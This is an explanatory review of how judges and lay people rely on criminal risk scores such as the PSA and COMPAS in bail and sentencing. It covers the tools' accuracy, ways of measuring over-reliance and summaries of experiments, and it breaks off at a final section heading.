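# Over-reliance on risk scores in simulated bail and sentencing decisions

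## Risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that uses facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, to estimate the chance of rearrest, reconviction or missing court. Its output for one defendant, a number or a category (low, medium or high), is a risk score. Judges in the United States and many other high-income countries see these scores when they decide whether to jail someone before trial and when they choose a sentence. The scores are advice that judges do not have to follow.

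Critics worry about over-reliance, which means giving a score more weight than its accuracy or its proper role in the decision justifies. Evidence that scores influence judges doesn't establish over-reliance, because a score that never changed a decision would be useless. To test for it, researchers have run experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public decide simulated cases, some with a score and some without. Interpreting those experiments requires knowing what each decision is for and how good the scores are.

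Risk assessment tools are widely used. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, had reached 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts by December 2025. A 2019 survey found that close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions had a pretrial tool, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* (Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues, 2025) describes adoption as still increasing. However, judges in New York City do not follow the recommendations, according to Shang's *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (2025).

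### What the judge decides

A pretrial hearing usually comes soon after arrest. The judge has the charge, the defendant's record and perhaps a page of risk scores. The prosecutor may ask for detention, money bail or conditions such as electronic monitoring. The defence lawyer speaks about the defendant's job, family and address, and then the judge rules. Courts often take these cases in batches and spend only a few minutes on each, though some hearings run longer. Illinois ended money bail in 2023 under the Pretrial Fairness Act (PFA). *Pretrial Hearings Before and After the PFA*, which drew on courtroom observation in the state, found that hearings about release conditions were brief and often uncontested. When the state sought detention, the median hearing lasted 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county.

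A defendant at the bail stage is legally innocent. R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) explains that the court cannot punish the defendant and may restrict liberty only to secure the person's return to court or, where the facts support it, to protect the public. The judge therefore weighs the risk of flight or new crime against the defendant's liberty. Statutes list the factors to consider but rarely specify how much each one counts. Florida's list, which appears in the survey *State Laws on RATs*, includes the offence, the weight of the evidence, family ties, employment, finances, mental condition, criminal record and past court attendance, but does not specify their relative importance.

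A sentencing hearing follows a guilty plea or a conviction. A probation officer has usually written a presentence report on the offence and the offender's life, which in some courts comes with a risk score. The lawyers argue over what makes the crime more or less serious, the offender may speak, and the judge decides the sentence. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) lists several parts of that decision that risk can affect: the choice between prison and a community sentence, the length of the term, restrictions such as electronic tagging, and referral to treatment.

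When sentencing, a judge must weigh blame and deterrence as well as risk, and a risk score measures neither. Someone who kills a pedestrian through reckless driving may be unlikely to offend again but still deserve prison in most judges' view. Youth tends to raise a risk score, while a judge may think it lowers blame. A judge could therefore over-rely on even a perfectly accurate score by giving too little weight to blame and deterrence. Bail decisions depend much more on risk, but no score can determine how much risk justifies jailing an unconvicted person.

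### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The PSA uses nine factors to predict three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) contains the full points tables. Staff score the factors using only administrative records. The same organisation's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids them to use juvenile history or anything the defendant says in an interview.

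Take a 21-year-old arrested for car theft, with another charge still pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. The points add up like this (a dash means that the factor plays no part in that prediction):

| Fact in the record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
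| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No prior felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No prior violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date, past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
| No prior sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No violence flag** |

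If the same defendant were two years older, at 23, they would lose two points and drop from 5 to 4 on the new-arrest scale. If the current charge were assault instead of car theft, the violent-arrest total would rise from 2 to 4 and trigger the violence flag. This would be true for either a felony or a misdemeanour assault, because under the manual, staff ignore the level of the charge on this factor.

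The judge receives the answers on all nine factors, the two scaled scores and the flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to combine the three results into one. The same organization's *How the PSA Works* explains that each jurisdiction also writes its own release conditions matrix, a table that matches combinations of scores to conditions of release. Two counties can therefore make different recommendations for the same scores.

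Severson and colleagues examined outcomes for released defendants in 10,872 New Mexico felony cases. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 on the new-arrest scale, 66% had no new arrest or charge before their case ended, as did about 60% of those who scored 6. Among defendants with a violence flag, 87% had no new violent arrest or charge, compared with 95% of those without one. The scores do distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk defendants, and outcomes worsen at every step up the two scales, but the top categories include many people who would not reoffend if released.

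### How COMPAS works

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, now Equivant. It draws on an interview and the criminal file. In FindLaw's text of *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 challenge to the use of COMPAS at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court describes the output as a chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale of one to ten. A separate part of the report covers needs such as housing and substance abuse. According to the opinion, the tool was meant to help a corrections department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment, which is different from setting the length of a prison term.

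The ten COMPAS scores are ranks, each covering roughly a tenth of the people assessed. A score of 8 means that a defendant ranks above about 70% of a comparison group, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) labels scores of 1 to 4 on its failure-to-appear scale low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In a validation of the recidivism scale for people on probation, New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) found that rearrest rates rose from 9.1% at score 1 to 64.1% at score 10. The rate for the whole high-risk group was 53.8%.

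Labels make risk scores easy to misread. The federal courts' pretrial instrument sorts defendants into five levels. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, fewer than 20% of people at the fifth level face a new charge while on release, though a reader might suppose that level means a risk of 80% or more. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, cite psychological research in which mock jurors who saw a label such as "high risk" greatly overestimated the probability behind it. They want instruments to state how large the risk is and which outcome it refers to.

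### Formulas, mostly without machine learning

Most of these tools are actuarial formulas of an old type that add up a short list of factors, each with a fixed weight, although public debate often treats them as artificial intelligence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment and judges, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. The review found only one real-world use of more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

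Machine learning may not have become the dominant method for scoring criminal risk because it gains most from rich data such as images, sound or text, where it can find complicated patterns. Criminal risk tools use a handful of facts, such as age, criminal record and pending charges, and tests of whether machine learning predicts crime better from these have given mixed results. Machine learning is also harder to explain in court.

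### How accurate the scores are

The simplest measure, the share of correct predictions, can be very misleading. If 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts "no" for everyone is right 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore mostly report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 means that every reoffender scored above every non-reoffender.

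*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (2021), a systematic review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, is the main evidence on pretrial tools and covers 11 studies of six instruments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize its AUCs as ranging from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.70 means that when a tool compares, for example, a defendant who is later rearrested with one who is not, it ranks them in the wrong order about three times in ten. Fazel and colleagues found a wider range for sentencing tools, 0.57 to 0.75, in studies with more than 500 participants and no involvement by the tool's developers. In New Mexico, the PSA had an AUC of 0.713 for court appearance, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for the violence flag, so a judge who relied equally on all three results would be relying too much on the flag.

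The reviewers disagree about how to describe such numbers. Desmarais and colleagues report "good to excellent" validity and Fazel and colleagues report poor to moderate performance, although the two ranges largely overlap. The disagreement is partly about standards. A common scale in criminology rates anything above 0.71 as good or better, but Fazel's team declined to use such cut-offs because they vary so much between studies. The less favorable description seems the safer guide for a judge deciding about a single defendant.

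AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Doubling everyone's estimated risk would leave it unchanged. Calibration measures whether predicted rates match actual ones, such as whether 20% of people given a 20% risk reoffend. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel's team collected reported calibration, both for Static-99, a risk tool for sexual offending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

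### What a score leaves out

An instrument scores a defendant as a member of a group with similar records. Moore and colleagues point out that the score doesn't account for facts that might make this person more or less dangerous than the rest of the group. The PSA's nine factors, for example, don't include a new job, a specific threat against a witness or a serious illness. Lawyers have to supply such facts, and a judge who considers only the score will miss them. Moore and colleagues also object that many tools combine felony and misdemeanour arrests, so a high score may mostly reflect the chance of another petty charge.

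Developers of risk tools use arrests or convictions as a stand-in for crime because nobody can count all the crimes that released defendants commit. Police never learn of many crimes, and some of the people they arrest have committed no crime. The number of arrests in a neighbourhood also depends partly on how heavily officers patrol it, and a tool trained on arrests reproduces that pattern in its scores. Missed court dates are easier to record but just as easy to misinterpret. The Appeal notes that most people who miss court are not running away, and that some have no home, have no childcare or forgot the date.

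The data are also incomplete because researchers can observe outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. If judges detained some defendants because of a danger that the record did not show, those outcomes are a poor guide to what the detained defendants would have done if released.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

A judge can err by trusting an imperfect risk score too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect other information, including signs that the recommendation is wrong. Judges might be prone to it because a crowded bail docket leaves only minutes per case and the score is quicker to absorb than anything else on the page.

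Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. An experienced judge who can see and question the defendant may well doubt that a score calculated from nine facts adds anything.

Anchoring pulls a judgment toward a number seen earlier, whether or not that number is informative. Sentencing is prone to it because a judge has to turn a sense of how bad a crime was into a number of months, with no natural scale. Of the three, anchoring has the firmest evidence from judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments on jurors and professional judges, as well as a study of real sentencing records. Most of that work concerns numbers other than risk scores, such as a prosecutor's demand, and a risk score of 7 out of 10 is not in the same units as a sentence of 30 months.

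## How an experiment can show that someone relied too much on a score

An experiment that compares decisions with and without a score can establish that the score influences people. To establish over-reliance, researchers also need a standard for how much influence would have been right. They use three:

- A person over-relies by giving the score more weight than its accuracy justifies, so that a smaller adjustment would have produced a better estimate of risk.
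- A person over-relies by following scores that are wrong.
- A person over-relies by letting risk crowd out other things that the law tells the court to consider.

These standards can disagree. A judge who neglects blame and deterrence because of a perfectly accurate score over-relies only by the third.

### Weight of advice

To apply the accuracy standard, researchers need a number for how far someone moved toward the score. The usual one is the weight of advice. A participant estimates the risk, sees the advice and then estimates again:

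weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A participant who first estimates 40%, receives advice of 70% and gives a final estimate of 55% has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, used this measure with 1,019 people who had experience in policing or law. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and forecast the chance of another felony within two years. They then received advice and could revise their forecast. Most of them (79%) gave the advice less than half the weight in their final forecast.

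The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, although the advice may have made the person more confident. It also ignores direction. Someone who drops from 40% to 25% after receiving advice of 70% gets a weight of 0.5, the same as someone who rises to 55%. Someone who overshoots the advice and moves to 85% gets 1.5.

### How much weight accuracy justifies

A weight of 0.5 may be too much or too little, depending on how good the two estimates are. Economists have a method for finding the best weights when combining forecasts, which the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, sets out the version with two forecasts.

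Suppose that neither the person nor the algorithm is systematically too high or too low. Let σh be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors, σa the spread of the algorithm's errors, and ρ the correlation between them. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated. If it is close to 1, the two nearly always err in the same direction. Someone who gives the score weight w ends up with:

final estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × score

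The final error mixes the two original errors in the same proportions, so its variance (the square of its spread) is:

(1 − w)²σh² + w²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa

As w increases, this variance falls and then rises again. The lowest point is where its derivative with respect to w equals zero, and solving for w gives:

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) ÷ (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

Suppose a person's errors have a spread of 0.30, or 30 percentage points, and a score's errors have a spread of 0.20. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight on the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.13, or 0.69. If their correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 0.06 ÷ 0.07, or 0.86. The table gives the spread of the final errors for different weights.

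| Weight given to the score | Spread of final errors, ρ = 0 | Spread of final errors, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.33 | 0.211 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.218 |
| 0.69 | **0.166** | 0.201 |
| 0.86 | 0.177 | **0.196** |
| 1 (copies it) | 0.200 | 0.200 |

By this standard, a person who moves a third of the way toward the score uses it too little, and does worse than someone who copies it. The person who copies it relies on it too much but loses little accuracy, especially when the errors are correlated.

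Correlation raises the best weight on the score in this example because the person's less accurate estimate then adds less new information. Claeskens and colleagues show that the best weight stays between 0 and 1 only while the correlation, ρ, is below the smaller spread divided by the larger, which is 0.67 here. When ρ reaches 0.67, the person's own estimate adds nothing.

It therefore matters whether people and risk tools make mistakes about the same defendants. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) examined this for COMPAS and human predictions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the 2018 study found systematic differences between the two but no way to use them to improve the predictions.

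### When the formula fails

The derivation assumes unbiased estimates. If a tool overstates everyone's risk, a judge should correct for that before deciding how much weight to give it. The derivation also treats overestimates and equally large underestimates as equally bad. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights depend strongly on how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and a judge may well think it worse to jail a harmless person than to release a risky one.

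Researchers also have to estimate the spreads and the correlation from limited data. Claeskens and colleagues show that errors in the estimated weights carry over into the combined forecast, which helps explain why a plain average often predicts better than weights calculated to be optimal. So a participant who averages their own estimate with the score is not obviously making a mistake, and a small gap between someone's actual weight and the calculated one is weak evidence of over-reliance.

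Over-reliance on a score matters most in court when the judge knows something the score leaves out. Suppose a defendant has just bought a one-way ticket abroad. The tool doesn't account for tickets, so its estimate of the chance of a missed hearing deserves little weight in this case, even if it deserves a lot in most others. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to give the score the same weight whether or not they have such information. Someone who did that could give it a sensible weight on average while relying on it too little in ordinary cases and too much when they had information it lacked.

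Extra information doesn't always give a judge a good reason to override a score, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish relevant facts that a tool cannot observe, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour.

### Double counting

A judge who reads a criminal record and then sees a score computed from it may count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 15% of defendants in a court miss a hearing. The judge sees that this defendant missed a court date last year and raises the estimate to 30%. The tool uses only the same missed date and also gives 30%, so the estimate should stay at 30%. A judge who mistakes the score for an independent second opinion will raise it further. The missed date multiplied the odds by about 2.4, from 15:85 to 30:70, and multiplying them by 2.4 again gives a risk of about 51%. The weight of advice cannot detect this mistake because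 the first estimate and the advice were identical.

Economists call this error correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model its effects. In their model, the person and the algorithm draw on a common pool of information, and the results depend on how much of the algorithm's information the person already has:

- With little overlap, even a person who double counts does better with the algorithm's advice than without it.
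- With moderate overlap, a weak algorithm makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them.
- With high overlap, giving the person advice is never the best arrangement. Either the person or the algorithm should decide alone.

An informative score can therefore make decisions worse. This seems to be a real danger with the Public Safety Assessment, because judges receive the answers on all nine factors alongside the scores computed from them. But the scores overlap with those answers less than they appear to. A judge who knows that a defendant has a pending charge may not know how much that raises the risk, and the score can supply this information.

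Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found evidence of double counting among radiologists. The 227 participants assessed chest X-rays with or without an algorithm's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved their assessments on average, but seeing the predictions did not, even though the algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In the model that best fitted the results, radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight and also treated its predictions as independent of what they had seen in the same X-ray. People can therefore double count even when their weight of advice is low, and the average weight alone would not reveal this.

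### Following scores that are wrong

Much research on human-AI decisions defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, the definition given in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a version in which a person over-relies if they start with the right answer, receive wrong advice and switch. If the person's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell from the final answer whether they relied on it.

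Counting how often people follow wrong advice is simple when advice is plainly right or wrong, but a risk score is a probability. A score of 30% is not wrong just because the defendant is rearrested, since it means that about three in ten such defendants will be. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting this way can mislead researchers.

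In a hypothetical experiment, a participant and an algorithm disagree in 100 cases about whether the defendant will be rearrested. The algorithm is right in 60 cases and the participant in 40, but nothing in the files indicates which of them is right in a given case. The participant would do best by following the algorithm every time, which would get 60 cases right. A participant who instead follows it in 80 cases chosen at random can expect to get 56 right. Of the 44 mistakes, 32 come from accepting wrong advice and 12 from rejecting good advice. By the usual definition, this participant's main problem is over-reliance, yet they would do better by following the algorithm more often.

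Guo and colleagues propose a different test. In cases where a person's own prediction differs from the algorithm's, they measure how often the person follows the algorithm and compare this with how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. A higher rate than the ideal is over-reliance. They then calculate separately how much the person loses by following the algorithm at the wrong rate and by following it in the wrong cases. When they applied this to an experiment with law-school admission questions, participants followed the algorithm too often but lost little by doing so. They lost much more by accepting its answers to the wrong questions.

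Another way to define a wrong score is as one that differs from what the tool's own formula should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied such scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave staff a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. For the highest removal scores, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. Because of a software fault, some scores were calculated from wrong inputs, including zeros where the records had other values. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

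The tool influenced the staff, but they did not follow it blindly. Among reports whose recalculated score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They investigated 66% of all reports that the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of those that it marked by mistake. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Those choices seem to have been good, since more than half of the investigations in the underscored group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the rest. Staff were less successful with scores that were too high, where a clear difference appeared only in the top range.

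This is good evidence that staff kept using other information. It doesn't show that they noticed the errors, since they may have just responded to an alarming phone call. It also doesn't rule out over-reliance, because nobody knows how many of the wrongly marked reports staff would have investigated without the mark. The 57% could include some investigations that only the faulty score prompted. The errors were also often small, and they did not occur at random.

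De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the staff's success that may not hold in a courtroom. Staff could look up the correct records in the county's data system, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. A judge with a few minutes and a page of scores may have no way to check them. The closest court example the researchers cite is Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

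### When risk crowds out other considerations

The first two standards concern prediction, but judges make decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about child welfare staff, who may trust a risk score and still reasonably depart from it because of a recent investigation or what the caller said.

To test whether a score makes participants give risk too much weight, an experiment has to record their estimate of the risk separately from their decision. Otherwise, a rise in detention could mean either that participants think the defendant is more dangerous or that they give danger more weight.

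Data on rearrests cannot show how much risk should count. Suppose an experiment finds that showing a score strengthens the effect of risk on sentence length and weakens the effect of the crime's seriousness. Whether that is over-reliance depends on what the law requires of the sentence. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about this when a statute lists factors without ranking them.

### What each design can show

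Researchers have used four main designs, sometimes in combination.

| Design | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Show the score to some participants and hide it from others | Whether the score changes predictions or decisions and, if the outcomes are known, whether it makes predictions more accurate | Cannot show how the score's influence compares with that of the case facts |
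| Show a false score | Whether people follow the score when the facts point the other way | Participants may have good reason to trust a score that they cannot check |
| Vary the score and the case facts independently | Whether the score outweighs particular facts | Can produce implausible cases, such as a clean record with a very high score |
| Ask for an answer before and after showing the score | How far each person moves toward the score | Giving a first answer may change how people use the score |

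To show that a score outweighs other information, an experiment must vary the two independently. In real files, a long record and a high score usually come together, so a judge who detains more high-scoring defendants may be responding to the record alone. Changing only the score while holding the facts fixed isolates the score's effect, but doesn't measure the record's effect for comparison. If researchers vary both at random, they might find that moving from a low to a high score raises the detention rate by 20 percentage points, while adding two past convictions raises it by 10.

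The score's apparent advantage in that comparison depends partly on the range the researchers chose, and ten past convictions might have outweighed the score. Giving the score more weight than a single fact also isn't necessarily over-reliance, because a score that summarises nine facts should usually count for more than any one of them.

Researchers can calculate a weight of advice for an individual case only if they ask for a first answer, but judges often receive the score together with the file, before they have formed a view. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an online experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which some participants predicted rearrest before seeing the algorithm's estimate and others saw the estimate straight away. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, the participants who answered first followed the algorithm at a rate closer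 to the ideal, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Results from one procedure may not carry over to the other. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the problem in one version of their study by having radiologists assess the same patient with and without the algorithm at least two weeks apart, so that the earlier answer was no longer fresh in their minds.

In any design, researchers have to tell participants enough to work out the right response. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that people cannot show bias in a task if they had no way to find the correct answer. Participants need to know how the researchers will judge their answers, and either the probability of the outcome or enough information to calculate it. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the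 39 that claimed to find flawed human decisions, only 10 had given participants this information in at least one version of the task.

This objection applies especially to risk scores, because they are easy to misread. If an experiment never tells participants how many people with a given score are rearrested, apparent over-reliance may only show that the score was badly labelled. The result would still matter for courts that present scores in the same way.

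## Experiments in which lay people predict reoffending with a score in front of them

In many experiments on risk scores, researchers recruit members of the public through websites that pay people for short tasks. The participants read about real defendants whose later behaviour is already on record, so researchers can check every prediction. In most of these experiments, participants make predictions instead of deciding bail or sentences, so the results can show whether people give a score more weight than its accuracy justifies, or follow it when it is wrong, but not whether they focus on risk and neglect other considerations.

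People are not very good at predicting reoffending without help. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that lay people were about as accurate as COMPAS. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, point out that this holds only for the pooled answers of many people, and that COMPAS did better than individuals. According to Yale Scientific, a student magazine, Lin and colleagues found in 2020 that an algorithm outperformed people even on a measure that allowed for differences in how common reoffending was, although the algorithm's accuracy was only 67%. A participant who sees a score should therefore usually move toward it, and the experiments test how far participants move.

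### Doing worse than the score on the screen

Green and Chen ran their experiment in June 2018. They first built a risk assessment tool from Justice Department records of 47,141 felony defendants released before trial. About 30% of these defendants had missed court or been arrested again. The tool used age, type of offence, and the numbers of past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of tools used in real courts.

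Each of the 554 participants read short profiles of 25 defendants, drawn at random from a set of 500. They estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested if released. The profiles contained the five facts the tool used, plus the defendant's race and gender. A control group of 250 saw only the profiles, and a treatment group of 304 also saw the tool's prediction.

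Participants received $2 plus up to 8 cents for each prediction, in proportion to a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, people get the highest expected reward by reporting the risk they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 30% can expect a reward of 0.79 for saying 30%, 0.75 for saying 50% and 0.70 for saying 0%.

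| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of defendants with no violation whose predicted risk was above a 50% cut-off. Seeing the score improved participants' predictions on both measures, but they still did worse than the score itself. Over their 25 defendants, 23.7% of participants did better than the score and 64.1% did worse.

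If the 500 defendants violated release at the same rate as the full dataset, someone who answered 30% every time without reading the profiles would have earned a reward of about 0.79. That is higher than the control group's reward and about the same as the reward of the people who had the score.

Participants were also poor judges of their own performance, and tended to earn less the more confident they said they were. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy had no clear relationship to how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants, even though its average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. But participants never learned what the defendants went on to do, so they had almost nothing to base these ratings on. They did have a fair idea of how much the score had influenced them.

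To measure that influence, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average predictions for the same defendant:

influence = (average with the score − average without it) ÷ (score − average without it)

If the control group averages 30%, the score is 50% and the treatment group averages 42%, the influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. This is a weight of advice for a whole group, using the control group's average in place of the predictions the treatment group didn't make before seeing the score. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

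Participants did not over-rely on the score by the accuracy standard, since they would have earned more by copying it. Among the 156 who described their strategy, the 10 who said they simply followed the score earned an average of 0.81, the 9 who said they ignored it earned 0.77, and the rest earned 0.79. The first two groups are very small, and the results don't prove that copying the score was the best strategy, because combining it well with one's own judgment can work better than using either alone. But the participants who combined them did worse than the score alone, which suggests that they departed from it in the wrong cases.

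### Different responses for Black and white defendants

When the score was lower than the control group's estimate, it had nearly the same influence for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, so participants were more willing to raise their estimate of a Black defendant's risk. Green and Chen call this a "disparate interaction" because the bias comes from how people use the score and would not show up in a test of the score itself.

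The difference looks smaller in percentage points. Where the score was higher, it raised predictions by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). When the researchers counted every prediction separately instead of averaging by defendant, the gap was about the same size but significant (p = 0.003). The second test is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the predictions were about the same defendants.

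Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%), and below it less often (29% compared with 37%). Race itself had no significant effect on these departures once the researchers accounted for the rest of the profile. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with violent charges, more arrests and convictions, or a missed court date, and Black defendants in the data had longer records on average. The tool had already counted those facts, so participants counted them twice, giving too much weight to the criminal record rather than to the score.

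The score closed about 59% of the gap in reward between unaided participants and the tool for both Black and white defendants, and it did not make predictions less accurate for Black defendants. But participants who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

### Advice that seldom changed an answer

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) recruited 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, and showed them all the same 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants first predicted, yes or no, whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction, along with a statement that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again. Everyone received £2 regardless of accuracy.

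Participants changed their answer in only 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the program's.

The 7.6% figure understates the advice's influence, because participants already agreed with the program in 71.7% of cases and had no reason to change those answers. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%.

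By the accuracy standard, even 23% was too little reliance on the program. When two yes-or-no answers conflict, exactly one is right, so the accuracy figures imply that the program was right in about 64% of the disagreements. Unless participants could tell which cases it had got wrong, they would have been right most often by switching to its answer every time.

The counts reported by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that when the program contradicted participants, they gave way at least as readily if it predicted a new crime as if it predicted none. Disagreements in which the program predicted a new crime and participants did not fell by 26%, from 309 to 229. Disagreements in the other direction fell by 18%, from 1,149 to 939. The researchers also report that the advice had more effect when the program predicted no new crime, but participants were more pessimistic than the program, so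 they disagreed with those predictions far more often and had more occasions to change their minds.

The researchers then tried to get people to use the advice more. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended had no detectable effect, and neither did starting with a run of mostly correct advice. Paying 20p for each correct answer and deducting 20p for each wrong one didn't increase switching either. With only 20 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

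In two further groups, participants earned 10p whenever they agreed with the program, whether or not it was right, and the share of answers they changed roughly doubled. Accuracy reached 64.5%, the highest of any group, in the version with the heavier penalty for wrongly departing from the advice, and stayed at 61.3% in the other. The higher figure is further evidence of under-reliance, since participants became more accurate when pushed toward the program.

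### Scores moved up or down

*Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (Vaccaro, 2019) tested deliberately wrong scores, whereas the first two experiments showed participants a tool's genuine predictions. Participants rated the risk of 40 Broward County defendants. One group saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, with scores kept between 0 and 10.

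Ratings of the same defendants averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores. On average, the gap between the two groups' ratings was 57% of the gap between the scores they had seen.

This result is the closest of the three to over-reliance, because participants followed scores that were wrong by design, but they had no way of knowing that. A score of 2 or 8 does not look absurd next to a short profile of a defendant whose true score is 5, and someone who believes the score comes from a working tool has good reason to move their prediction toward it. Hullman and colleagues' objection to such tasks therefore applies here.

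Vaccaro calls the effect anchoring, but participants had reason to think the number was informative. Separating anchoring from reasonable trust would also require a group of participants who knew the number was arbitrary.

The experiment shows that a person who sees only a short profile of the defendant is a poor safeguard against a faulty score. The participants had no records to check the score against, unlike the child welfare staff in Allegheny County.

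Vaccaro also tested real COMPAS scores, with 225 participants in three groups. One group saw only the defendants' profiles, another also saw the scores, and the third saw the profiles, the scores and a warning about the tool. The first group was right 54.2% of the time and the second 51.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing the scores produced no gain in accuracy, even though COMPAS itself was right for 65.0% of the same defendants.

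### Why the results seem to conflict

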